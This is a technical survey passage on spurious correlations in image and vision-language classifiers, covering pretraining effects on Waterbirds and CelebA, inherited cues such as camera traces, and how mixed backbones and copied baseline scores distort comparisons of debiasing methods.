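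Effective robustness is also hard to interpret on this dataset. It needs a baseline of models trained from scratch with a range of accuracies, but ERM networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds reach only about 89% on average. Judging a pretrained network at 97% means extrapolating the baseline well beyond the models that define it. For someone who needs a classifier that recognises waterbirds on land, the absolute gain matters more than effective robustness.

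### Too few images to learn the bird

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on ImageNet, where a network trained from scratch has about 1.2 million images to learn the core features from. Waterbirds has 4,795. When pretraining supplies the bird features that ERM fails to learn from those images, it is making up for a lack of data, not correcting a bias.

The generative classifier learned from the same 4,795 images and scored well above 50%, the most a background-only classifier can reach, so the number of images is not the whole explanation. Its image encoder had been trained on other data, but the classifier still reached 61.7% with a simple encoder fitted only to Waterbirds. Larger ERM networks, up to ResNet-152, did no better than a ResNet-50.

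Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. Once an ordinary classifier fits most images by their background, its loss on them is close to zero, and they provide almost no gradient for learning about birds. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, including the bird. On the CivilComments text benchmark, the gradient from the common group quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one, which supports this explanation. So ERM from scratch fails on Waterbirds both because the dataset is small and because the background makes much of it uninformative for this kind of training.

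The generative classifier had effective robustness on CelebA. In a preliminary comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and found that pretraining helped but did not close much of the gap. This agrees with the CLIP result of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

### Better features and the same biased last layer

In the theorem, features are fixed and pretraining changes only the starting weights. In a real network, pretraining also changes the features. If, in the worked example with only daytime photographs, pretraining produces a bird feature that matches the label 98% of the time instead of 90%, that feature's best weight rises to ln(98/2) = 3.89, while the background keeps its weight of 2.94.

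| Bird feature matches the label | Data for fitting the weights | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | biased | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 0% |
| 98% | biased | 3.89 | 2.94 | 98% | 98% |
| 90% | balanced | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 98% | balanced | 3.89 | 0 | 98% | 98% |

The average accuracies are for data with the original 95% correlation. As in the odds calculation for frozen features, stronger evidence from the bird now outweighs the background. Pretraining raised WGA from zero to 98% without removing any of the bias.

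Real features can be partly right, so the change is less abrupt. A biased last layer still does damage when the features are good, and retraining it with DFR gave a 22-point gain in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* also notes that a linear last layer can pick up spurious correlations, so it evaluates pretrained features with a last layer fitted to data from the shifted distribution.

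This also limits what Cohen-Wang and colleagues' in-support results can show about features. They measured whole fine-tuned networks, including last layers fitted to the biased data. Such a network could have much better features and still have an effective robustness near zero.

### Few exceptions make a shift nearly out-of-support

One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own results suggests another reason why pretraining helps on Waterbirds. They repeated the spurious-tint test with different proportions of class-specific tints. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness at most proportions, but clearly more when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. They suggest that with so few randomly tinted training images, the test set is close to out-of-support, and that a pretrained model extrapolates better from those few images.

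Waterbirds is even more strongly biased, at 95%, and has a similar number of exceptions. It has 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, while the randomly tinted tenth of ImageNet has about 120 images per class. By this reasoning, pretraining should give some effective robustness on Waterbirds as well as higher accuracy, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test this dataset.

They connect the same idea to the text experiments of Tu and colleagues, in which pretrained language models learned from a few hundred exceptions to a misleading rule. They think pretraining gives limited help there and does not remove the underlying bias.

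CelebA has a larger number of exceptions (1,387 blond men), and a network trained from scratch already learns hair colour well. For both reasons, pretraining has less to add.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers a linear classifier on fixed features, where it exactly separates what training changes from what it leaves alone. Fine-tuning a deep network changes the features at every step, so a direction that the training data do not use at first may come into use later. The separation is therefore only a tendency in deep networks, and experiments are needed to show how strong it is.

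The assumption that the loss has a minimum also fails in many realistic cases. If some weights classify every training image correctly, doubling them makes the classifier more confident and lowers the loss, so no weights minimize it. This happens when a network fits all of its training images, as large ones often do on these benchmarks. It also happens in nearly every case where a linear classifier has more features than training images, even though such a classifier automatically satisfies the assumption that the data leave some directions unused.

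When the loss has no minimum, the weights grow indefinitely, and their direction approaches that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. The part of the starting weights orthogonal to the data does not change, but it matters less as the other weights grow. A weight of 3 on the night feature is influential when the other weights are 2.20 and 2.94, but negligible once they reach 220 and 294. Very long training can therefore gradually remove the benefit of pretraining, even for inputs unlike the training data.

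The scale of the features also starts to matter. When the loss has a minimum, multiplying the background feature by five divides its weight by five and leaves every prediction unchanged. The widest-margin classifier, however, relies more on high-variance features unless they are whitened. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues, a classifier with many noise features used a large spurious feature to fit most of the data and noise to fit the remaining 10% or so. A pretrained backbone that represents birds with larger values than backgrounds could therefore make the last layer rely more on the bird, even though the training data are just as biased.

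Whitening improved results on Waterbirds, which suggests that scale has a large effect in practice. Under the theorem's assumptions, whitening would not change any prediction within the training data's range. But Holstege and colleagues also penalised large weights, which is enough to make scale matter even when the loss has a minimum, so the result doesn't show which assumption failed.

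## Spurious features learned during pretraining

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that training a linear classifier never changes its weights in directions absent from the training data, so whatever pretraining put there stays, including mistakes. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) made the same argument two years earlier and tested it on deep networks by deliberately introducing a mistake during pretraining.

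### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

They pasted a small yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet-1k, which has 118 dog classes, and left the labels as they were. The square became a spurious cue for dogs. They trained one ResNet-18 on the altered collection and another on the original, then adapted both to smaller datasets whose training images had no squares. Finally, they pasted the square onto test images that the adapted networks had classified correctly and measured how often the prediction became wrong:

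P( *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *y* | *f*(*x*) = *y* ), where *T* adds the square to image *x*.

The network pretrained on the original collection is a control, because a square can also cause errors by hiding part of the picture.

| New training data | Frozen backbone | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| no squares | bias survives | bias survives, but is weaker |
| squares spread evenly over all classes | bias partly survives | bias disappears |

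Planting more squares made the pretrained network more sensitive to them but had no clear effect on the adapted network. The bias carried over even when only a small share of images was altered. In a repeat on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, the bias survived in every frozen backbone, but after full fine-tuning all of them were less affected by the square than ResNet-18 was.

Frozen backbones are probably the harder case because a new last layer cannot remove the square's signal if it is mixed into features that the new task needs.

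Salman and colleagues found the same effect with cues from real photographs. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on images where people appeared only with dogs, then adapted it using 485 cat images and 485 dog images without people. The presence of a person still strongly affected its predictions, whether or not the backbone was frozen during adaptation.

Another network learned to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA portraits in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. After further training on women only, with equal numbers of old and young, it was still more likely to call men old. Adding men in equal numbers did not remove the bias when the backbone was frozen.

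With the 64 edited CelebA portraits, by contrast, a CLIP model's pretraining helped it classify men after training only on women.

### Cues that come with ImageNet

Networks can carry spurious features over from pretraining even when nobody planted them in the data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class and a "chainlink fence" class, and networks trained on it respond to any yellow circle or chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues overlaid these shapes on test images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. Networks pretrained on ImageNet then put a disproportionate share of the images into particular CIFAR-10 classes, even after full fine-tuning. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch still spread their predictions almost evenly across the classes.

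Finding such cues usually requires someone to guess them, or test images on which the network fails. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, propose a method called BEE that needs neither. It uses the fact that CLIP represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space:

1. Fit a last layer to frozen CLIP features, starting each class's weights at CLIP's vector for the class name. Training moves the weights towards whatever helps on the dataset.
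2. Caption the training images automatically, extract phrases, and use a language model to discard any that relate to a class.
3. Score each remaining phrase *c* for each class *k*, and keep the highest scorers as suspected spurious cues:

score(*c*, *k*) = *w*_k · *M*(*c*) − min over *k*′ of *w*_k′ · *M*(*c*),

where *w*_k is the weight vector of class *k* after training and *M*(*c*) is CLIP's vector for the phrase.

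For ImageNet's "fire truck" class, one suspect was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, checked them by hand, and ran several ImageNet classifiers on them. They did the same for a Bernese mountain dog with and without a plate of shrimp, a cue for "American lobster". The table gives the share of images that each network labelled correctly:

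| Network | Peafowl | Peafowl with firemen | Bernese mountain dog | Dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 100.0% | 5.3% | 99.8% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100.0% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | 100.0% | 81.5% | 95.2% | 72.6% |

The CLIP model classified 93.4% of the images of peafowl with firemen as fire trucks. Of the four models, it had the broadest pretraining and the largest drops in accuracy, but the comparison is biased against it because BEE picked the cues from a classifier built on CLIP's own features. The examples were also chosen as showcases, so they establish that such cues exist but not how common they are.

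Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the cues come more from the fine-tuning dataset, which is ImageNet in their experiment, than from the foundation model, since networks without CLIP pretraining fail on the same pictures. The standard Waterbirds protocol uses ImageNet for pretraining, so a ResNet-50 has already learned the firemen cue before it is fine-tuned. Whether the cue survives fine-tuning on Waterbirds is untested, but Salman and colleagues' results suggest that it is more likely to survive in a frozen backbone.

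Identifying a spurious cue by name can help when the training data contain no exceptions to it. With the rare groups removed from Waterbirds, a last layer trained on CLIP features had a WGA of 43.2%, and group DRO did no better (38.9%). Penalizing last-layer weights that favour one class when a cue flagged by BEE as possibly spurious is present raised WGA to 57.9%. The same penalty with randomly chosen phrases in place of those cues gave 46.6%. On CelebA, the gain was less than one percentage point.

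### Traces of the camera

Some cues learned during pretraining are invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 frozen backbones for information about how a photograph was taken and stored. The researchers blanked out 95% of each image to hide its content, then trained a linear classifier to name the camera's manufacturer from the features. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be 11% accurate. Every model trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, exceeded 20%, and some passed 30%.

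To test whether this affects recognition, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a backbone had to pick its partner as the most similar image in a collection. Some models were almost perfect when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but scored below 85% when the wrong answers came from the same type as the given photograph. Image-caption models had the largest drops.

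*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) traces the effect to the pretraining data. Photographers use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, for example, so camera settings help predict captions. The researchers tested this explanation by recompressing ImageNet-1k. They gave each class its own JPEG compression setting, applied it to a chosen share of the class's images and compressed the rest at random. As that share grew, a ResNet-50 trained on the images relied more on compression. It also became more sensitive to image resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images, while weak ones made no noticeable difference.

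They also measured the natural correlation between JPEG settings and classes using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. It was small in both datasets, at 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, but across four architecture families the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to these traces. Training recipes differed slightly between the two sets of weights, so the data may not explain the whole difference. However, ImageNet-21k weights gave much better WGA on Waterbirds in Ghosal and Li's survey, so the same weights can be more robust to backgrounds but less robust to image processing.

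The effect on an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy is modest. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in points, between the most and least favourable arrangements. For compression and resizing, the classifier labels a test image by its nearest neighbours among stored images. The stored images that share the test image's processing are either those of the right class (most favourable) or those of the wrong classes (least favourable). The camera column uses the paired photographs.

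| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k | Ordinary accuracy | Compression | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| With added colour changes, greyscale and blur | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| With a linear correction to the finished features | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| With both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Stronger augmentation lowered ordinary accuracy by about a percentage point but raised accuracy on ImageNet Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0% and on ImageNet-R from 34.5% to 37.7%. Stojnić and colleagues do not establish how much these traces distort the benchmarks that researchers use to compare backbones.

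### UrbanCars: two cues at once

The cues a backbone learns in pretraining also complicate attempts to repair its features. In the UrbanCars benchmark, a classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars in composite images. The background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are both spuriously correlated with the label. The combinations of label, background and object form eight groups.

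Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, applied several published debiasing methods to frozen CLIP features from UrbanCars and then fitted a linear last layer. One of the methods, PRISM, asks a language model to guess the spurious cues from the class names, writes descriptions that vary those cues, and learns a projection of the features that ignores them. PRISM-mini removes the cue directions without any training. The researchers also ran both with the true cues supplied by hand. These are the scores on the worst group in which both cues mislead:

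| Method | Language model guesses the cues | True cues supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.71% | – |
| PRISM | 3.23% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% | 20.97% |

The scores are consistent with a test group of only 62 images, of which PRISM classified 2 correctly and the plain classifier 24. That gap is too large to be noise.

PRISM fails partly because the language model guesses the wrong cues. It can guess that country cars appear in the countryside, but it can't easily guess which objects the dataset's creators added to the images. Giving PRISM the true cues helped but did not close the gap. Mertia and colleagues note that CLIP's directions for the two cues overlap (their cosine similarity is 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. PRISM lowered overall accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5%, which suggests that the projection also removed information about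 the cars.

Debiasing frozen features can help even with several cues. When the classifier chose the closest caption instead of using a trained last layer, two other methods reached 58.1% and 61.3%, well above the plain linear classifier. Debiasing can also fail with only one cue. On Waterbirds, all four methods that adjust image features using text did worse than the plain last layer (73.7%), although PRISM beat it on two other single-cue datasets.

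Mertia and colleagues' own method uses no text. Among pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% share a background or an added object, compared with 94.8% of the pairs that CLIP places closest together. They learn a linear map that pushes these close pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar images of the same class. The method reached 81.2%.

The backbone mattered about as much. With no debiasing, the worst group scored 38.7% with CLIP, 62.9% with SigLIP and 80.7% with DINOv3, a self-supervised model. These are single runs, but the 42-point spread is larger than the difference any of the published methods made to CLIP.

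A larger backbone is not a dependable remedy. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, scored 194 image-caption models by closest caption, with no training on the benchmarks. They correlated the scores with model size and with the number of pretraining images, and also compared models that differed only in size:

| Score | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of pretraining data | Average change with size alone |
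|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA WGA | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars WGA | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

The last figure averages 12 gains and 13 losses, so size had no consistent effect on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Models trained on filtered data scored up to 25 points higher on average than models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data. Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering alone for that gap, although the models also differ in architecture.

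Closest-caption scores depend on the captions as well as the backbone. In Mertia and colleagues' tests, the same CLIP features scored 0% when classified by closest caption and 38.7% with a trained last layer.

### Why Waterbirds and CelebA can miss inherited cues

Waterbirds and CelebA each test for one known spurious cue. Other cues hardly affect worst-group accuracy if they are rare in the test images or equally common in every group.

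Suppose a classifier's backbone causes it to misclassify every photograph from one type of camera, and 2% of the images in each Waterbirds group come from that camera. This lowers WGA by at most two points, which is small compared with the variation between published ERM baselines. But if half of the photographs in a later application come from that camera, the classifier gets at least half of all the photographs wrong. Group-balanced retraining such as DFR would not help much, because the last layer can only learn to discount a cue that appears in its training images.

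UrbanCars adds a second cue, but its creators chose that cue too. *SPELUNKA* (2026) instead uses captions and a language model to search automatically for unexpected associations in vision-language models, without labelled groups.

### SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from model errors instead of a chosen cue to build SpuriVerse, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to select errors that a spurious cue could explain. To check each cue, they generated images with and without it and kept the question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 cues, such as ski poles that lead a model to say a walker is skiing.

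In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, the best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the 124 original questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best closed model scored 35.0% in the published version and 37.1% in the preprint. Scores fell below chance partly because the questions were all ones that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. The generated images with the cue are a fairer test, and the best score on them was 51.5%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

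A prompt warning about spurious cues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the original questions from 37.9% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning the model on generated images for some of the cues raised its accuracy on unseen cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its overall performance by about 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on these shortcuts for some of its correct answers.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the leading models of late 2026. Some newer open models still have the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, among others, on different benchmarks. Training the models not to infer an object from its usual background made them report absent objects less often.

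## Comparing methods when papers use different backbones

A paper that proposes a new training method usually has a table comparing the method's worst-group accuracy (WGA) with that of ten or more older methods. The ranking is informative only if all the methods started from the same pretrained network and were tuned with similar care. Authors often copy the older scores from earlier papers, which makes both conditions hard to check.

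### Five papers from 2025 and 2026

Five recent papers illustrate the range of practice. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built a benchmark by pasting objects from ImageNet photographs onto other backgrounds at different sizes and positions, then compared ERM, JTT and DFR on it. The other four papers each propose a method:

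- Park and colleagues proposed SCER, the penalty on spurious directions in the features.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, proposed NSF. It treats an image as belonging to a rare group if its features lie closer to another class's average than to its own, and retrains the last layer on an even mix of rare and common images.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, extended NSF into CHORD, which also searches for rare images in the features of other pretrained networks.
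- Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, proposed D2CP. It uses an image generator to find the spurious cue, then trains a few extra input vectors, called prompts, while the backbone stays frozen.

| Paper | Date | Backbone for images | Pretraining data | Baseline scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corner Cases* | May 2025 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | all rerun |
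| SCER | November 2025 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, by the SubpopBench settings it follows | copied on Waterbirds and CelebA, rerun on ColorMNIST |
| NSF | December 2025 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet, by the DFR settings it follows | not stated |
| D2CP | June 2026 | frozen ViT-B/16 | not stated | copied on Waterbirds and CelebA, partly rerun on two other datasets |
| CHORD | November 2026 | ResNet-50, plus six frozen networks during training | ImageNet for the ResNet-50 | the better of the published score and a rerun |

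Copied scores can disagree even when the backbone is the same. Park and colleagues list JTT's Waterbirds score as 72.0%, taken from SubpopBench, while the D2CP, NSF and CHORD tables list 86.7%, taken from the original JTT paper. Both scores are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A new method that reached 88% would beat JTT by 16 points in one table and by just over one point in the others. For group DRO, the four papers list Waterbirds scores of 78.6%, 86.5%, 90.7% and 91.4%.

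The CHORD rule of taking the better score protects against weak reruns but not against mixing scores from different versions of a benchmark. On the text benchmark CivilComments, the older methods in the CHORD table score between 68.7% and 70.1%, and the four newest between 79.5% and 80.5%. Park and colleagues list 70.6% for group DRO on the version of CivilComments with 16 groups and 80.4% on the version with four. Li and colleagues say they compare all methods under the same group definitions, but mixing the two versions could also produce a ten-point jump.

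### A ViT-B/16 against copied scores

Zhao and colleagues compare D2CP with 15 earlier methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, using copied scores for all 15. They say they did this for fairness, which is reasonable because people usually tune their own method better than a rival's. But the copied scores also depend on the backbones used in the original experiments, which Zhao and colleagues do not list.

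The JTT scores match those in the original JTT paper, so they come from an ImageNet ResNet-50. The group DRO score of 86.5% on Waterbirds is about five points below the best result in the original group DRO paper, so its source is unclear. At least one other baseline was designed for vision-language models like CLIP. The table therefore probably mixes several backbones, and these may not include the ViT-B/16 that D2CP uses.

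D2CP reached 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, 0.9 and 0.7 points above the best earlier method that trains without group labels. Changing the backbone can move a score by more than that in either direction. CHORD scored 3.7 points lower on Waterbirds and 1.7 points lower on CelebA with a ViT-B/16 than with a ResNet-50. On a shared backbone, D2CP's lead would be larger if the ViT-B/16 lowered its scores similarly, but the lead might vanish if its ViT-B/16 had stronger pretraining. The comparison shows that D2CP scores in the same range as good methods while training about 0.1% as many parameters as the backbone contains, but not that D2CP is the better method.

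The D2CP ablations are more useful because they all use one backbone. ERM scored 75.0% on Waterbirds and 67.4% on CelebA, and the full method scored 16 and 24 points higher. In another test, the main part of D2CP was trained with different background labels. WGA on Waterbirds was 75.3% with random labels, 83.3% with the labels D2CP inferred, and 90.4% with the true labels.

D2CP also needs some group labels in practice, since Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint to test by its WGA on the validation set.

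### The name of a backbone is not enough

Three papers report ERM scores for ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds: 89.3% (Ghosal and Li, with ImageNet-21k weights), 79.0% (the CHORD paper) and 75.0% (the D2CP paper). On CelebA, the CHORD paper reports 39.7% and the D2CP paper 67.4%. The papers differ in whether they froze the backbone and in how they sampled images, and neither the CHORD paper nor the D2CP paper names the pretraining data for its ViT-B/16. The architecture alone is therefore not enough to predict the score, which varies by 14.3 points on Waterbirds and 27.7 points on CelebA.

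The same is true of ResNet-50. Fatima and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet-1k, on objects pasted into the corner of an unrelated background, where the object filled a quarter of the picture:

| ResNet-50 weights | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images | Accuracy on pasted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training recipe | 76.1% | 46.6% |
| Recipe with heavy data augmentation | 80.3% | 36.4% |
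| A third set of public weights | 80.2% | 55.6% |

Two networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy differ by 19 points, so "ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet" is an incomplete description. Authors could easily name the exact weights.

A method can also use pretrained networks that do not appear in the final classifier. CHORD deploys a ResNet-50, but its training uses six other frozen networks, including CLIP, to help decide which images to treat as rare. On CelebA, WGA was 84.3% with the ResNet-50's features alone and 89.1% with all seven networks. When Li and colleagues replaced the splits from the six extra networks with random ones, WGA fell to 75.3%. Using the extra networks is legitimate, and the paper lists them, but they add nearly five points to CHORD's score, and the other methods in its table did not have them. Part of CHORD's lead over a method that used only a ResNet-50 therefore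 comes from additional pretraining.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Even when every method uses the same backbone, their ranking depends on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares the published SubpopBench scores of the same methods on different datasets. All the image scores come from one ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

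Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, animals and plants in six contexts such as grass or dim light. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about as much between methods on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, so the disagreement isn't due to one benchmark having become too easy.

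The top-ranked method can also change when the methods are rerun. When Bell and colleagues ran them themselves under the SubpopBench protocol, the best on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of images from different groups. It scored 87.0%, whereas SubpopBench had published 91.0% for DFR.

They propose three conditions that a benchmark should meet before anyone uses it to rank methods:

1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
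2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores, measured by the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third condition needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues use a statistic *K*, which estimates how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

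*K* = log [ P(*Y* | *X*, *M*_RW) / P(*Y* | *X*, *M*_ERM) ].

*X* and *Y* are the images and labels of the worst group in the test set. *M*_ERM is a network trained with ERM. *M*_RW is the same network trained the same way, except that each training image is weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. *K* compares how probable the correct labels are under the two networks. If the ERM network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.2 for one gull on a forest path and the reweighted network gives it 0.6, the log of 0.6/0.2 is about 1.1. A *K* near zero means that reweighting made no difference, so the spurious correlation is probably not what makes the task hard.

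The statistic changed as expected when the datasets were altered. It rose with a stronger correlation or more noise in the birds, and fell with more noise in the backgrounds. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, had the same *K* as the original (1.32).

| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
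| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | class-balanced loss |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | group DRO |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT (classifier retraining) |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | group DRO |

The convergent validity score measures how fast agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* grows, so higher is better. ImageNetBG, which has images from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, meets none of the three conditions. MultiNLI fails the third. NICO++ had a *K* of −0.47, which may explain DFR's poor rank there. A new last layer can give less weight to a misleading cue, but that helps little if the cue wasn't causing the errors.

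### How the verdicts depend on ResNet-50

*K* depends on the network as well as the data, as Bell and colleagues intended. They argue that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how often the cue and the label go together, how easily the model learns the cue, and how easily it learns the label. For example, a network that sees only greyscale images cannot use a link between colour and label, however strong.

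Pretraining changes how easily a network learns both birds and backgrounds, so *K* should change with it. Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for every image benchmark and BERT for text, and did not recompute *K* with another backbone. When they recomputed it with group DRO in place of reweighting, the new values of *K* had a correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. With other learning rates and batch sizes, the correlation stayed above 0.9.

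In earlier results, a stronger backbone greatly reduced DFR's gain over ERM on Waterbirds but only slightly reduced it on CelebA. If *K* follows the same pattern, Waterbirds and CelebA would look much less alike on a stronger backbone. The method scores would also change, so both sides of the convergent validity calculation could shift. This guess about *K* is based on accuracies, which are only loosely related to the probabilities in *K*.

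ImageNetBG's failure may also be partly due to the backbone. Its images come from ImageNet, which the ResNet-50 had already learned to classify. We would expect a network that has learned the classes well to show only small differences between groups, and a network trained from scratch might show larger ones.

The verdict on MultiNLI has a further problem. Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that *K* values from a ResNet and from BERT can't be compared, and they leave CivilComments out of a later analysis for that reason. But they had only two text benchmarks, so each could be compared with only one other, which is not enough to fit a slope. The convergent validity scores for MultiNLI and CivilComments must therefore rest partly on comparisons between ResNet and BERT.

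Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners compute *K* for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. They compared this rule with two simpler ones on eight datasets. The simpler rules pick the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. The closest-benchmark rule was best or tied for best on five datasets, beating the all-benchmark choice (group DRO) by 0.2 to 2.2 points. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images taken indoors and outdoors, it did 3.6 points worse than group DRO. The evidence for the rule is weak even on ResNet-50, and a practitioner with a different backbone would also have to recompute *K* for every benchmark.

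### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires at least that every method start from the same weights and have the same tuning budget. SubpopBench already works this way. For each method and dataset, it tries 16 random hyperparameter settings and trains the best one three times, for 19 runs in all. Park and colleagues report that one step of group DRO took 0.0915 seconds on their hardware, and that they trained for 5,000 steps on Waterbirds and 30,000 on CelebA. At that speed, 19 runs take about 2.4 hours on Waterbirds and 14.5 on CelebA. Rerunning all 15 of D2CP's baselines on both datasets would take one such machine about ten and a half days if each method takes as long as group DRO, which is substantial but feasible for a small group.

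Testing methods on a second backbone doubles the compute, but Izmailov and colleagues, with 78 models, and Liu, Xu and colleagues, with a grid of architectures and pretraining datasets, have shown that it is feasible. The grid gives some evidence that rankings hold across backbones, since Group DRO beat group balancing on all four, by 3.7 to 10.7 points. However, that is only one pair of methods on one dataset, and the gap between them is large. Differences of a point or two, which are what most new methods claim, could easily reverse.

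Most papers that do try a second backbone test too few methods on it. Li and colleagues compared CHORD only with ERM on a ViT-B/16, as they had done for NSF on the smaller ViT-S. These comparisons show that each method still helps, but not whether it keeps its rank among other methods. Fatima and colleagues tested five pretrained architectures but ran JTT and DFR only on a ResNet-50, so DFR's lead over ERM on their hardest images, 59.8% against 57.6%, may not hold on the other architectures.

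A frozen-feature baseline needs much less compute, since extracting the features takes one pass over the images and fitting a last layer takes seconds. Izmailov and colleagues ran such a baseline when they tested DFR on unchanged pretrained features. A method that trains the backbone should beat that score on the same network, or its training has added nothing. D2CP's table contains no DFR result, and DFR on the unchanged ViT-B/16 would have been its most informative row. Because DFR uses group labels, it would serve as a reference point rather than a direct competitor.

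Caltech's warning about overlap between CUB and ImageNet is a reason to check other benchmarks against the pretraining data. Comparing file checksums takes little compute, but no check is possible when a paper doesn't name its pretraining data. Fatima and colleagues' benchmark avoids overlap only in its test images, which derive from ImageNet's separate validation set. Its training and validation images derive from ImageNet's training images, which the ResNet-50 was pretrained on.

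The hardest requirement to meet is the one Joshi and colleagues argued for, a dataset that a network can learn from scratch. Their SpuCoAnimals only partly meets it. CelebA does, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking, because its binary gender label reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Without CelebA, researchers would need to build a new dataset of natural photographs, with known groups and enough images to teach the core feature.

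The main objection to all this is that practitioners start from pretrained models anyway and want to know which complete system works best. For them, a table of mixed backbones is acceptable if it lists the backbones, and results from models trained from scratch are irrelevant. The objection has less force against testing several backbones. A practitioner in late 2026 is unlikely to choose an ImageNet ResNet-50, and a ranking established only on that older network does not show whether a method still helps on the backbone they will use.
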